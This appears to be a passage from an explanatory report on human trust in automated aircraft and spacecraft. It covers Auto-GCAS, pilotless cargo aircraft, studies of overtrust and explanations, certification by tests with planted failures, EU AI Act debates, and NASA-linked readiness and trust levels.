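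Researchers who use several measures of trust should say which one they will rely on if the measures conflict. Behaviour is usually the one to rely on when deciding whether a supervisor will fly the landing safely. Explaining that behaviour, and predicting whether it will change, also requires asking the supervisor.

### Auto-GCAS, a machine that takes the controls from fighter pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is a rare example of a highly automated system that researchers could study from flight test into everyday service. It prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26 per cent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Some pilots are disoriented or concentrating on a target. Others have lost consciousness in a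 hard turn, which incapacitates them for 12 seconds on average, plus another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). A jet at 250 metres per second covers nearly 7 kilometres in those 27 seconds.

Auto-GCAS locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, predicts its path and compares that path with the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

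Development of Auto-GCAS began in 1984 and took thirty years, partly because few budget holders wanted it. Niedober and colleagues recount that US funding had run out by 1996, so the team found a partner in Sweden. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their accidents. A study in 2005 and 2006 concluded that ground-warning systems had not changed the rate of crashes into the ground and that fighters could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS.

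Pilot culture was another obstacle. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) reports a saying that such crashes weed out the weak, and that some decision-makers still believed good pilots don't crash. Combat equipment also tended to be funded before safety equipment, so supporters presented Auto-GCAS as both. Rumours did further damage, including one that blamed the system for a crash in an aircraft that did not have it.

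The designers of Auto-GCAS ranked three principles in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and then it protects nobody. A system that could prevent 98 per cent of crashes but was switched off half the time would prevent only 49 per cent, fewer than one that could prevent 80 per cent and stayed on.

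The second principle had to be quantified. In 1997 test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort and rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had acted sooner or later than they meant to. Earlier work had used height above the ground, but the tests showed that time was a better measure. Pilots did not consider a recovery a nuisance if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

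That finding ruled out a system that only gave warnings, so the designers had to automate the recovery. Even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to react consistently, so a warning early enough to be useful comes earlier than pilots like. The 1.5 seconds that pilots would tolerate also became an engineering limit on the combined errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted manoeuvre. At 250 metres per second, those errors could use up no more than 375 metres.

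Flight testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. This result implies, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 560 recoveries in similar conditions. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

### What the pilots said about it

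Before the system entered service, Koltai and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, report that its ability to avoid false alarms did the most to build the pilots' trust. Its reliability also helped, as did its use of the recovery manoeuvre they had learned in training. Most were comfortable with a computer that did the whole job and told them afterwards. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 of the engineers which level of automation they were comfortable with, and 80 per cent chose the same one.

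Eleven of the pilots marked their trust on the calibration graph. They tended to start well below the diagonal and end just below it, and they attributed the remaining gap to healthy scepticism. This is limited evidence that their trust was well calibrated, because they plotted it against the capability they perceived rather than the system's actual capability. A pilot who greatly overrated the system, and trusted it accordingly, would also have been on the diagonal.

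The interviews also contained signs of both misuse and disuse. Three of the 15 pilots said having Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one had been more comfortable flying lower because of it. Several others thought it would be good for their colleagues but did not expect to need it themselves. The pilots disagreed about a pair of arrowheads on the display that come together as a recovery approaches. They help a pilot anticipate the system or pull up first, but a pilot could also use them to judge how low it is possible to fly.

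Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that test pilots who helped to develop a system may well favour it. Pilots in ordinary squadrons provide better evidence of trust. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and found that they generally liked the system and trusted it appropriately. News of saved lives increased trust. To the researchers' surprise, an activation did not harm a pilot's reputation, which removed one likely reason for switching the system off. But the arrowheads could change how pilots flew, as some test pilots had feared. Pilots tended to blame faults on hardware, which protects trust in the software whether or not the diagnosis is right.

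*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) reports a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, which found a strong relationship between how useful they thought the system was and how they used it. Ease of use mattered less, and mainly because pilots found an easier system more useful. Only about 12 per cent of the pilots (some 17) had experienced an activation. The rest had to judge the system by training, reputation and other pilots' stories.

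By July 2020 Auto-GCAS had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. In 2022 the Air Force put the total at 12 F-16s and three F-22s, and The Aviationist still gave that count in November 2025. These saves are more convincing than most claims about prevented accidents because the system waits until the last moment, so there is seldom much doubt that the aircraft would have crashed. The count does not show whether some pilots now take more risks. To find out, the Air Force would need to compare how low they flew before and after the system was introduced.

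The US Marine Corps has tested a related system on its older F/A-18 Hornets. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports that 16 of the 64 test flights were flown specifically to check for false warnings and needless recoveries. The system warns the pilot first and levels the wings only if the pilot does not respond. By the Air Force's reasoning, some of those warnings will come earlier than pilots would like, though a needless warning is easier to forgive than a needless takeover. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin fitting Auto-GCAS to its newer Super Hornets and Growlers.

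### Trust from taxi to landing

Whereas Auto-GCAS flies for only a few seconds at a time, Wang and colleagues studied an aeroplane that flies the whole trip. The Canadian company Ribbit had converted this two-seat light aircraft to fly with or without a pilot. Between 2021 and 2023, it completed about 200 hours of test runs and flights, in summer and winter. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed recordings of the tests and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the aeroplane and how much trust each moment had required.

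| Phase | Trust required | What the crew did or felt |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very low | Pilots sometimes took over because the machine drove too gently for them |
| Take-off and first climb | Rising steadily | The pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the autopilot |
| Cruise | Fairly steady | Hands relaxed, and trust slowly rose |
| Landing | Highest of all | The pilot was again ready to take over |

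In cruise the machine always held its path more precisely than the test pilot and gave a smoother ride, so the slow rise in trust was justified. But in tests that measured stability by rocking the aeroplane back and forth at increasing speed, the pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the machine was, even though they knew it had finer control. Wang and colleagues suggest that the sense of being in control, and the stress of a ride like a roller coaster, outweighed that knowledge. A needless takeover in such a test would be disuse, even by an expert who knew how well the machine flew.

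The study's main weakness is that nobody recorded trust during the flights. The five participants reconstructed it afterwards, partly from clues such as body language and the moments when a pilot had switched the autopilot off. That makes the threshold model hard to test. If a takeover is used as evidence that the required trust exceeded actual trust, it can't also confirm that people take over when this happens. The participants had also worked on the tests. The analysis covers normal flights, so it gives little idea of how a serious failure would have affected their trust. It also seems a stretch to attribute the takeovers by Ribbit's pilots during taxiing to a shortage of trust, since they were impatient with a slow machine.

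### Trusting the wrong machine

In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. On 23 March, a battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, and the battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired. On 2 April, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

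The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. It recommended more human involvement and control. Over-trust was part of the problem, but the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss also criticised the classification criteria and the crew's training, which had given little attention to recognising false alarms. A more sceptical crew would still have had the same minute and the same misleading symbol, and scepticism helps only if people have the time and means to check the machine.

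People can over-trust a machine even after seeing it fail. Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room, and for half of them it performed badly on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot instead of leaving by the door they had come in through. Some may have guessed that a university experiment would not endanger them. But a supervisor might likewise assume that nobody would certify a dangerous aeroplane, and the crews of the 737 MAX had no reason to doubt their aircraft.

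In other settings, failures do correct trust. In one simulator study, the automation sometimes failed silently and began to follow the car in front too closely, and drivers' trust scores fell significantly afterwards. A lower score is not necessarily better, however, since a driver who stopped trusting the system altogether would have moved from over-trust to under-trust.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, measured how much of the evidence people checked before accepting a computer aid's advice, which is closer to measuring good judgement. Their 24 participants used the aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system, and those who had met a few wrong diagnoses in training later checked more of the evidence. The cargo company could do the same in its simulator by showing supervisors the detector's actual mistakes, in roughly the conditions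 where they occur. Supervisors shown randomly chosen faults would learn to distrust the camera, but not when to distrust it.

### When explanations help and when they only persuade

Designers often hope to calibrate trust by making a machine more transparent, which means showing people what it is doing, why, and how uncertain its outputs are. Controlled experiments support some forms of transparency much better than others.

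*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) is the study most relevant to aviation. Thirty instructor pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions with a neural-network-based aid that helped them detect and handle the ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse an initial response that wasn't working. Pilots can use an updated confidence display to judge whether to believe the aid in a particular case, which they can't do with an overall reliability figure.

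Mercado and colleagues (2016) studied people directing a team of uncrewed vehicles with help from a software agent that recommended plans. As the agent revealed more of its reasoning and predictions, participants became better at accepting its good plans and rejecting its bad ones. They also trusted it more, and their workload did not increase.

In other experiments, people trusted or agreed with a system more without judging better. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and the teams did no better with explanations than with the AI's confidence alone. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Those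 who could see the model's inner workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the person can do with the information. A pilot who sees low confidence can look for ice or try another response, and a vehicle operator can compare a plan with the mission's requirements. An explanation of why a review seems positive mostly gives the reader a reason to agree. Unless the explanation contains something the reader can check, it will sound just as plausible when the machine is wrong.

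For the cargo aeroplane, this favours showing supervisors how far the camera-based position differs from satellite navigation, rather than highlighting the pixels that most influenced the network's output. A confidence display would help only if the confidence were accurate, and a network can report high confidence in snowy conditions that were absent from its training data. The company should test any such display on approaches where the detector is wrong as well as on those where it is right, and count how often supervisors take over in each. If the display reduces takeovers equally in both, it has made supervisors more willing to accept the detector's output without helping them tell when it is wrong.

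### Passengers and the public

Passengers can't inspect a confidence display or take the controls. Most have never flown without a pilot, so their trust must come mainly from disposition and what they have heard. In 2017 the bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people and found that 54 per cent were unlikely to take a pilotless flight, while 17 per cent were likely to. The 17 per cent is higher than the 8 per cent support for pilotless passenger flights in the 2011 study, but the two surveys used different questions and samples, so they don't establish a trend.

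Wording and context can change the result far more. When EASA surveyed people in six European urban areas in 2021, 83 per cent had a positive first reaction to "urban air mobility", and 71 per cent were ready to try some form of it. The term covers delivery drones and air taxis with or without pilots, so someone who responded positively might accept a parcel from a drone but refuse to board an air taxi without a pilot.

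Better evidence about changes over time comes from surveys about self-driving cars. The American motoring organisation AAA found in early 2025 that 13 per cent of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle, up from 9 per cent a year earlier, and that about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. Its research arm, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), has combined nationally representative surveys from 2019 to 2025, keeping one response at random from each household that had answered in several years. Pilotless flight needs a similar series, with the same questions each year and separate questions for cargo, air taxis and airliners.

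Even a good survey measures what people say about a choice that most of them have not faced. By spring 2025, Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week, while most American drivers were telling AAA that they were afraid of such cars. Waymo's customers had chosen to ride, so they don't represent the public, but some of them had probably been nervous before their first trip. A passenger whose pilot has collapsed will press the Autoland button whatever they said in a survey, because the alternative is to land the aeroplane themselves.

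## Whether trust should count in certification

The cargo company's application could also include its supervisors' questionnaires, records of their takeovers, and a survey of people who live near the airfields. The authority would then have to decide whether any of this should affect the certificate.

### The argument for examining trust

The argument for counting trust has three premises:

1. An aircraft's safety in service depends on how people use it.
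2. How people use it depends on how much they trust it.
3. An authority should examine whatever an aircraft's safety depends on.

If all three are true, the authority should examine trust.

The first premise is easy to support. Suppose the aeroplane lands dangerously on 1 approach in 10,000 in dry conditions and 1 in 50 in snow, while a supervisor flying it by remote control does so on 1 in 1,000 in either. At an airfield where a third of landings are in snow, the result depends heavily on the supervisor's habits:

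| What the supervisor does | Dangerous landings |
|---|---|
| Leaves every landing to the aeroplane | About 1 in 150 |
| Flies every landing | 1 in 1,000 |
| Flies only the landings in snow | 1 in 2,500 |

The second premise is only partly true, because workload and company rules also affect what people do. Supervisors who trusted the camera completely could still achieve the best of these results if the company required them to fly every landing in snow. Under the third premise, the authority also has a choice, since it can examine the effects of trust by watching supervisors at work.

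But an authority can watch supervisors in only a limited number of situations. Knowing what supervisors understand about the machine helps to predict what they will do in other situations. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) propose a method that would examine this understanding directly. They note that autonomous systems may be most valuable where uncertainty is high, which makes such predictions more important.

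They would verify a system partly through its transparency, which means how well it conveys its goals, surroundings, progress, reasoning and share of the work. A car's satellite navigation does some of this when it announces that it is recalculating or has lost its signal. Designers, testers and users would each look for different evidence:

| Subject | Designer | Tester | User |
|---|---|---|---|
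| Intention | The design matches its intended use and users' expectations; goal-driven behaviour traces back to code | The system keeps to its programmed intentions in many contexts | The interface is intuitive, and interaction leaves the user feeling safe and competent |
| Environment | Sensors are accurate across a representative range and sensitive enough to inform the user of changes | Changes in sensor data match changes in the surroundings | The user knows how the system gathers information and how conditions affect its abilities |
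| Task | The system performs effectively; behaviour traces back to code | It meets performance standards in diverse scenarios | The user can anticipate its next action |
| Reasoning | The logic traces back to code | Behaviour fits the system's programmed moral rules | The user can follow the logic and see why errors happen |
| Teamwork | Handovers between person and machine trace back to sensor inputs | Handovers come at sensible decision points | The system shows who is doing what and when a handover is safe |

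They name a sixth subject, the state of the human, but list no evidence for it.

They would then validate the system by having people train with it in increasingly difficult scenarios. The cargo aeroplane's supervisors might face a fading radio link, two sensors that disagree or landings that the camera system handles badly. In early sessions, instructors would help, for example by slowing the action down, pointing out a missed cue or asking trainees to explain a decision. They would withdraw this help as trainees improved. Testers would add situations in which the machine's goals conflict, to see how it responds. By the end, trainees should be able to tell when the machine is trustworthy.

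An authority would need much of this evidence even if it did not care about trust. It would check the accuracy of the sensors anyway, and engineers cannot usefully trace a neural network's behaviour to its code. The proposal adds the evidence in the last column. An examiner can test some of it, for instance by pausing a simulation and asking a supervisor what the aeroplane will do next. But whether an interface feels intuitive is a matter of opinion, and Lyons and colleagues set no pass mark for any item. They also use the same exercises to teach people and to assess the system, so the final test would need scenarios that the trainees had not seen, just as a neural network is tested on data left out of its training.

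### The argument against

Trust in a machine can rise even when the machine has not improved. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot in a virtual building made mistakes while leading people to a meeting room, and then offered to guide them out in an emergency. An apology or explanation straight after the mistakes had no effect on trust, but the same words just before people decided whether to follow the robot restored trust completely, although its navigation was no better. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, report a Japanese study in which people were more likely to trust care plans prepared with AI if they knew a human was still involved in the decision. They warn that such an assurance might increase trust even if the human had little influence on the outcome.

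Trust also varies between people. Hobbs and Li cite studies in which Mexican citizens were more likely than US citizens to trust automated decision aids, and extroverts were more likely to do so than other people. If certification required a minimum trust score, the same aeroplane might pass in one country and fail in another. And trust changes after approval. One pilot in a study of automatic ground collision avoidance thought that a single mistake would probably make pilots switch the system off.

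The last two objections are not decisive, because flying skill also varies between people and changes over time, and authorities deal with that by setting a minimum standard for pilots and testing them repeatedly. The first objection is more serious, because it rules out treating trust as evidence that a machine is trustworthy. An authority that gave credit for high trust scores would also be rewarding companies for well-timed apologies, which can raise those scores.

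Tate objects to the idea that engineers can "build in" trust. A commander deciding whether to deploy a system needs assurance, its operator needs to rely on it appropriately, and the public wants to know that it serves acceptable ends. Tate argues that each important kind of trust takes deliberate work beyond design and testing, such as training and familiarisation. Unlike watchmakers, who can build accuracy into a watch in their own workshop, developers of an autonomous system often have to work with customers, users and the public to find out by trial and error what will lead each group to trust it appropriately.

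Design can still have considerable influence on trust. Pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS largely because it avoided needless interventions. News that it had saved lives also helped, but no designer could have supplied that in advance.

Tate and Lyons's group disagree less than their language suggests, because both rely on training as well as design. The items in the table above can be judged by Tate's criterion that an explanation is useful when it improves how people rely on the system or increases their confidence in a claim about it. A display that does neither should earn the applicant no credit, even if it makes the machine look more open.

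Allen and colleagues put trustworthiness first because aviation is safety-critical, and they want people to trust only trustworthy systems. They observe that people gain and lose trust for reasons they may not understand themselves. But they did not dismiss trust altogether, since they also asked whether users would justifiably trust the system in their project. A rule that fits these priorities is to deny a certificate if the evidence about the machine is weak, however well people rely on it, or if people rely on it badly.

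### Certifying appropriate reliance

Under such a rule, an authority would require evidence that trained users rely on the machine when they should and not otherwise, but would not require evidence that they like it. Lobel (2023), in *Behavioral Law & Policy of AI Trust*, similarly wants regulation to aim for the right amount and kind of trust, and *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* treats some distrust as a crucial part of using AI.

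Human-factors rules already do part of this. Section 25.1302 of the US rules for large aeroplanes requires flight-deck equipment to let trained, qualified crews safely perform all the tasks it is intended for. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The rule covers crew seated on the flight deck, not supervisors on the ground. It also sets no numerical limit on how often a crew may wrongly rely on the equipment.

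The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider this duty hard to enforce and argue that its focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. They want technical standards to refer to research on automation bias. Even an enforceable duty would be incomplete, because a tired supervisor who understands automation bias can still accept a bad approach.

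### A test with planted failures

The authority could test behaviour directly. The numbers in this example are invented, and a real project would derive its limits from the safety assessment.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Participants | 124 people who have completed the standard training, chosen at random from those whom operators plan to employ |
| Setting | A simulator with the real displays, normal shifts, the usual number of aeroplanes to watch and the operator's usual incentives |
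| Sound approaches | 20 per person, in which the aeroplane will land safely if the supervisor does nothing |
| Planted failure | One per person, without warning, such as a position error from low sun; the simulator reproduces any alarms that would really occur |
| Wrongful acceptance | The supervisor lets a failing approach continue until it is too late to abandon it safely; at most 5 per cent of failures |
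| Wrongful override | The supervisor takes over a sound approach without good reason; at most 2 per cent of sound approaches |
| Confidence | 95 per cent for each limit |

Limits on both wrongful overrides and wrongful acceptances are necessary, because a supervisor could avoid all wrongful overrides by never touching the controls, or all wrongful acceptances by flying every landing.

The 5 per cent limit would suit a safety case that relies on supervisors to stop 95 per cent of the dangerous errors that get past the monitor. If 59 supervisors all caught their planted failures, the result would support that figure. But a group that missed only 1 per cent of failures in the long run would have a 45 per cent chance of failing this test, because a single miss among the 59 is enough to fail. Allowing two misses among 124 people gives equally strong evidence, and the same group would pass 87 per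 cent of the time. Each person faces only one planted failure because somebody who misses one may well miss the next, so repeated tests of the same person would not give independent evidence.

Overrides are limited because needless takeovers do harm. In the earlier example, the supervisor's landings in dry conditions are ten times as dangerous as the aeroplane's. Taking over needlessly on 2 per cent of approaches would increase the risk by 18 per cent, and doing so on 20 per cent would nearly triple it. The assessors should base the margin of error on differences between supervisors, because one nervous person might account for most of the overrides.

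They should also report misses separately for each kind of failure. If both misses involved low sun, the overall pass would hide a weakness that matters on winter mornings. If 31 people faced each of the four kinds of failure, no misses on one kind would show only that supervisors miss fewer than about 9 per cent of such failures.

Supervisors would probably perform better in the simulator than in service. In the simulator, they meet a failure in one of 21 approaches, but at work they might wait months for one and become less alert. Lyons and colleagues cite a combined analysis of many experiments, which found that performance fell most after a failure when the automation had been carrying out actions itself. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) reports that human overseers are unreliable and may lack competence or have harmful incentives.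 For example, if the cargo company paid bonuses for punctual deliveries, supervisors might let doubtful approaches continue.

The authority could therefore require operators to plant unannounced failures in later refresher sessions and to repeat the full test after any major change to the displays. The type certificate could specify the displays and the training, while each operator's permission to fly could depend on its refresher results. Repeated testing would detect changes in reliance after approval, which a single test cannot do.

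### The authority's trust in applicants

An authority cannot repeat all of an applicant's work, so it has to trust the applicant to some extent. Random checks can show whether that trust is deserved. If a company's staff make 2,000 findings that parts of a design comply with the rules, and 5 per cent are wrong, 59 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong finding.

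If only one of the 2,000 is wrong, the same checks have a 3 per cent chance of including it, and that one might bring down an aeroplane. The authority should therefore examine the most dangerous functions itself. It should also check how the applicant rated the danger, because the rating of MCAS on the 737 MAX led the FAA to expect too little evidence. A company's good record can justify fewer random checks, but it is weak evidence about a function that the company has never built.

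Money can weaken an assessor's independence. Laux and colleagues point out that the private bodies that assess some systems under the AI Act charge fees, and that developers seem free to choose among them. An assessor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. A European aircraft maker cannot choose its assessor for an EASA type certificate, but manufacturers' employees who make findings on an authority's behalf still depend on the manufacturer for their pay.

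### What the public takes from a certificate

Most people who live under a flight path cannot judge an assurance case, so they have to trust the institutions that checked it. Laux and colleagues suggest that the public may see a developer's willingness to accept outside review as a sign of trustworthiness. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (Ho and Caals, 2024) describes the CE mark, which indicates that a product conforms to European rules, as a similar mental shortcut. The shortcut is useful only if untrustworthy products can't easily get the mark.

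Publishing more information does not always reassure people. After Britain required annual reports to Parliament on animals in scientific laboratories, the reports seemed only to increase mistrust of scientists. An authority should still publish the limits of each certificate, because people need them to judge whether their trust is justified.

Public opinion contains almost no information about whether an aeroplane can land on a wet runway, so certifiers should not treat it as evidence. But the public's expectations can matter when they affect the flight. Tate notes that a self-driving car's safety depends on how nearby drivers expect it to behave. Similarly, the pilot of a light aircraft near one of the forty airfields might wrongly assume that the cargo aeroplane will give way. The company should test for such misunderstandings, as it tests its supervisors.

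Distrust can also affect the rules themselves. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer studied how regulation emerged in several fields, including aviation, and found that public distrust was correlated with politicisation, which commonly leads to regulation. Legislators therefore have reason to consider surveys of public trust, even though a certification engineer would learn very little from them.

### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

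The AI Act affects civil aviation mainly through EASA's own rules, but a dispute about its wording is relevant to any certificate. The 2021 proposal for the Act required high-risk systems to be assessed before sale to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness", and their remaining risks to be acceptable. Laux and colleagues argue that this conflates trustworthiness with acceptability of risk. In their view, experts' judgement that a risk is acceptable does not establish that people should trust the system. They argue that trustworthiness has to be established and maintained over time through controls, communication and accountability, so it is futile to label a complex AI system trustworthy before it goes on the market.

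A drone that crashes once in 1,000 hours may pose an acceptable risk over farmland, but a clinic could not depend on it for urgent medicines. Conversely, the public might reject the small remaining risk of carrying passengers without a pilot, even if the aircraft did its job dependably.

Defenders of the Act give two main replies. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022) argues that the Act's concept of trustworthiness is mainly about managing risk, and is closer to the social institutions that support trust than to a personal attitude. A legal definition also makes it harder for companies to avoid regulation by adopting vague ethical codes. These replies explain why lawmakers might choose the definition, but meeting it would not prove that a machine does its job well.

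Ho and Caals deny that the Act conflates the two. In their reading, it is meant to create an environment in which people can trust AI, and it uses risk to choose practical stand-ins for trustworthiness. They also point out that the Act requires risk management throughout a high-risk system's life, which partly answers the complaint about a label fixed before sale. Their reading is reasonable as long as regulators remember that a stand-in can be wrong. For example, an assessment that found only acceptable risks would not show that the cargo aeroplane could deliver medicines in winter.

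Neither reply settles who should decide what is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue that these judgements support trustworthiness only if the people making them have legitimacy. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the AI Act's reliance on technical standards and conformity assessments could shift regulatory power to private actors. Laux's group favours more public participation, and The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) gives the example of putting laypeople on a board that assesses AI risks.

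Laypeople could help decide how many abandoned approaches are worth accepting to avoid hitting one person on a runway, even though they could not check the proof of a monitor. For the cargo aeroplane, the authority could ask people who live beside the airfields and people who depend on the island clinic, and leave engineers to show whether the aeroplane meets the resulting limit.

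## Autonomous spacecraft, where the real environment cannot be rehearsed

The cargo company could fly thousands more approaches before carrying any parcels if the authority required it, but the builders of a Mars lander get only one landing, in conditions they cannot fully reproduce on Earth.

Hobbs and colleagues list radiation, gravity and dust among the conditions that no ground test fully replicates. Testing in orbit is expensive, and it can endanger other people's property because debris from one collision may cause more collisions. As a result, few organisations will launch a prototype just to test it.

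Distance also prevents controllers from rescuing a spacecraft during landing. A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes, and a radio signal can take longer than that to reach Earth. The lander may therefore have touched down or crashed before controllers learn that its descent has begun.

Engineers rehearse what they can in parts. In 2021 the Perseverance rover landed using software that compares camera images of the ground with a map. Its developers had tested the method on pictures from earlier Mars landings, on data from a small research rocket, on helicopter flights over varied terrain and on a rocket that takes off and lands vertically. None of these rehearsals combined Martian gravity, air and ground. The rover landed within 5 metres of its target, and the software reached the top level of NASA's technology readiness scale. But one success in one attempt rules out only success rates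 below 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Because so few copies of any spacecraft are built, experience from other missions is more valuable. In *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, Jones, Stafford and colleagues urge American space agencies to record and share anomalies more thoroughly, after finding barriers to doing so. Designers can use shared records to learn which faults to plan for, but these records can't replace a fleet's operating hours, because the spacecraft differ.

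### Separate scores for readiness and trust

NASA's technology readiness levels run from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system that has worked on a real mission. Hobbs and colleagues, working for a partnership of NASA, the US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, argue that this scale assumes human controllers, who bring values and an understanding of context. An autonomous spacecraft takes over some of their authority, so the partnership's Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness (STAR) levels score the technology and people's trust in it separately, each from 1 to 9.

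The readiness score covers four aspects. Three of its nine levels give an idea of the progression:

| Aspect | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance: how far tests have shown that the autonomy works correctly | The team has identified performance measures and safety concerns | It works in real time with highly realistic inputs | It has passed all formal tests, including plausible abnormal situations |
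| Context: how well developed its role is, and its place in the intended environment | It runs in simulations with simplified models or ideal data | The team knows what computing power, memory and data it needs | It is part of the system that will use it |
| Implementation: how mature the code is | Research code, for researchers only | Prototypes of all the algorithms | Finished algorithms and interfaces |
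| Operations: how well it works with its operators | The team has identified users' concerns | Operators can see what it perceives and how it decides | Tests confirm that operators understand it well enough to direct it |

The trust levels progress from the system's designer to testers and then to operators. At levels 1 and 2, the designer finds the system's performance acceptable and then understandable. At levels 3 and 4, a tester reaches the same judgment, first in general and then across several conditions, including some that could cause errors. At levels 5 to 7, an operator must do so in a simulated, then a relevant, then an operational environment. Level 8 adds varied conditions, and level 9 requires acceptance by the whole community of operators.

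Hobbs and colleagues illustrate both scores with an imaginary company that wants to dock satellites using a neural network trained by trial and error.

| Level | Readiness: what the company has done | Trust: who accepts the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chosen the approach and considered its risks | The designer finds the approach reasonable |
| 2 | Trained a prototype on a spacecraft simplified to a single point | The designer finds that it performs as expected in simulation |
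| 3 | Added rotation and three-dimensional motion, and compared safety monitors | It performs acceptably in simulated tests |
| 4 | Used a detailed simulation that includes the forces of contact | A tester accepts it in several conditions |
| 5 | Run it in real time on a stand-in for the spacecraft on the ground | An operator accepts it on the stand-in |
| 6 | Installed it on the actual hardware and tried normal and abnormal inputs | Operators accept it on the flight hardware |
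| 7 | Launched it and practised with a simulated partner | Operators accept it for a few planned tasks in orbit |
| 8 | Docked two real spacecraft repeatedly, from different angles and in different light | An operator accepts it from many starting points and for other tasks, such as inspection |
| 9 | Used it successfully in several programmes, with continuous monitoring | All operators accept it and ask for it |

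A project's trust and readiness levels can differ. High trust with low readiness is overconfidence. A rushed prototype might reach trust level 7 by docking once in orbit and delighting its operators, even though its code had never met the flight standards of readiness level 6. The opposite problem, underconfidence, could arise if a fully qualified controller scored 8 for readiness but only 5 for trust because its operators understood it but would accept it only in a simulator. A few careful demonstrations in orbit might raise their trust a lot, whereas more engineering would probably do little.

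### Problems with the levels

The numbers rank the levels but don't measure the distance between them. The step from 6 to 7, which includes a launch, may cost far more than the step from 2 to 3, so a gap of two levels between readiness and trust has no fixed meaning. The definitions also don't explain how to score a system whose code is at level 8 and whose operator interface is at level 3. Reporting the four aspects separately would avoid hiding the weak one.

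The implementation entry for level 7 seems to be a mistake. It describes "early prototypes", in the same words as level 3, although level 6 already requires code that complies with all flight standards.

"Acceptable" is a more serious problem because nobody has defined it. One operator might accept a docking system that aborts one approach in ten, and another might insist on no more than one in a thousand. Hobbs and colleagues recognise that tolerable risk varies between missions, and suggest giving operators a choice of safety margins. But then a trust level earned on a cheap experimental satellite is little guide to how far the system can be trusted on a space station. A usable definition would specify the task, the failure rate and the evidence the operator had seen.

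The word "understandable" is a particular problem in the docking example. Trust level 2 requires performance that is "traceable and logical" to the designer, but the network in the example reaches that level by performing as the designer expected, which is a much weaker condition. A designer can correctly expect a network to dock without being able to trace why it fired a thruster. If the definition is applied strictly, the company might never get past level 1.

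The top trust level, which requires every operator to accept a system, may be unattainable. If each of 100 operators had an independent 99 per cent chance of accepting the docking controller, all of them would accept it only about 37 per cent of the time. Unanimity may also be undesirable, since an operator who refuses may have noticed a problem. A better target would be for a specified share of operators to rely on the system correctly in a test with planted failures.

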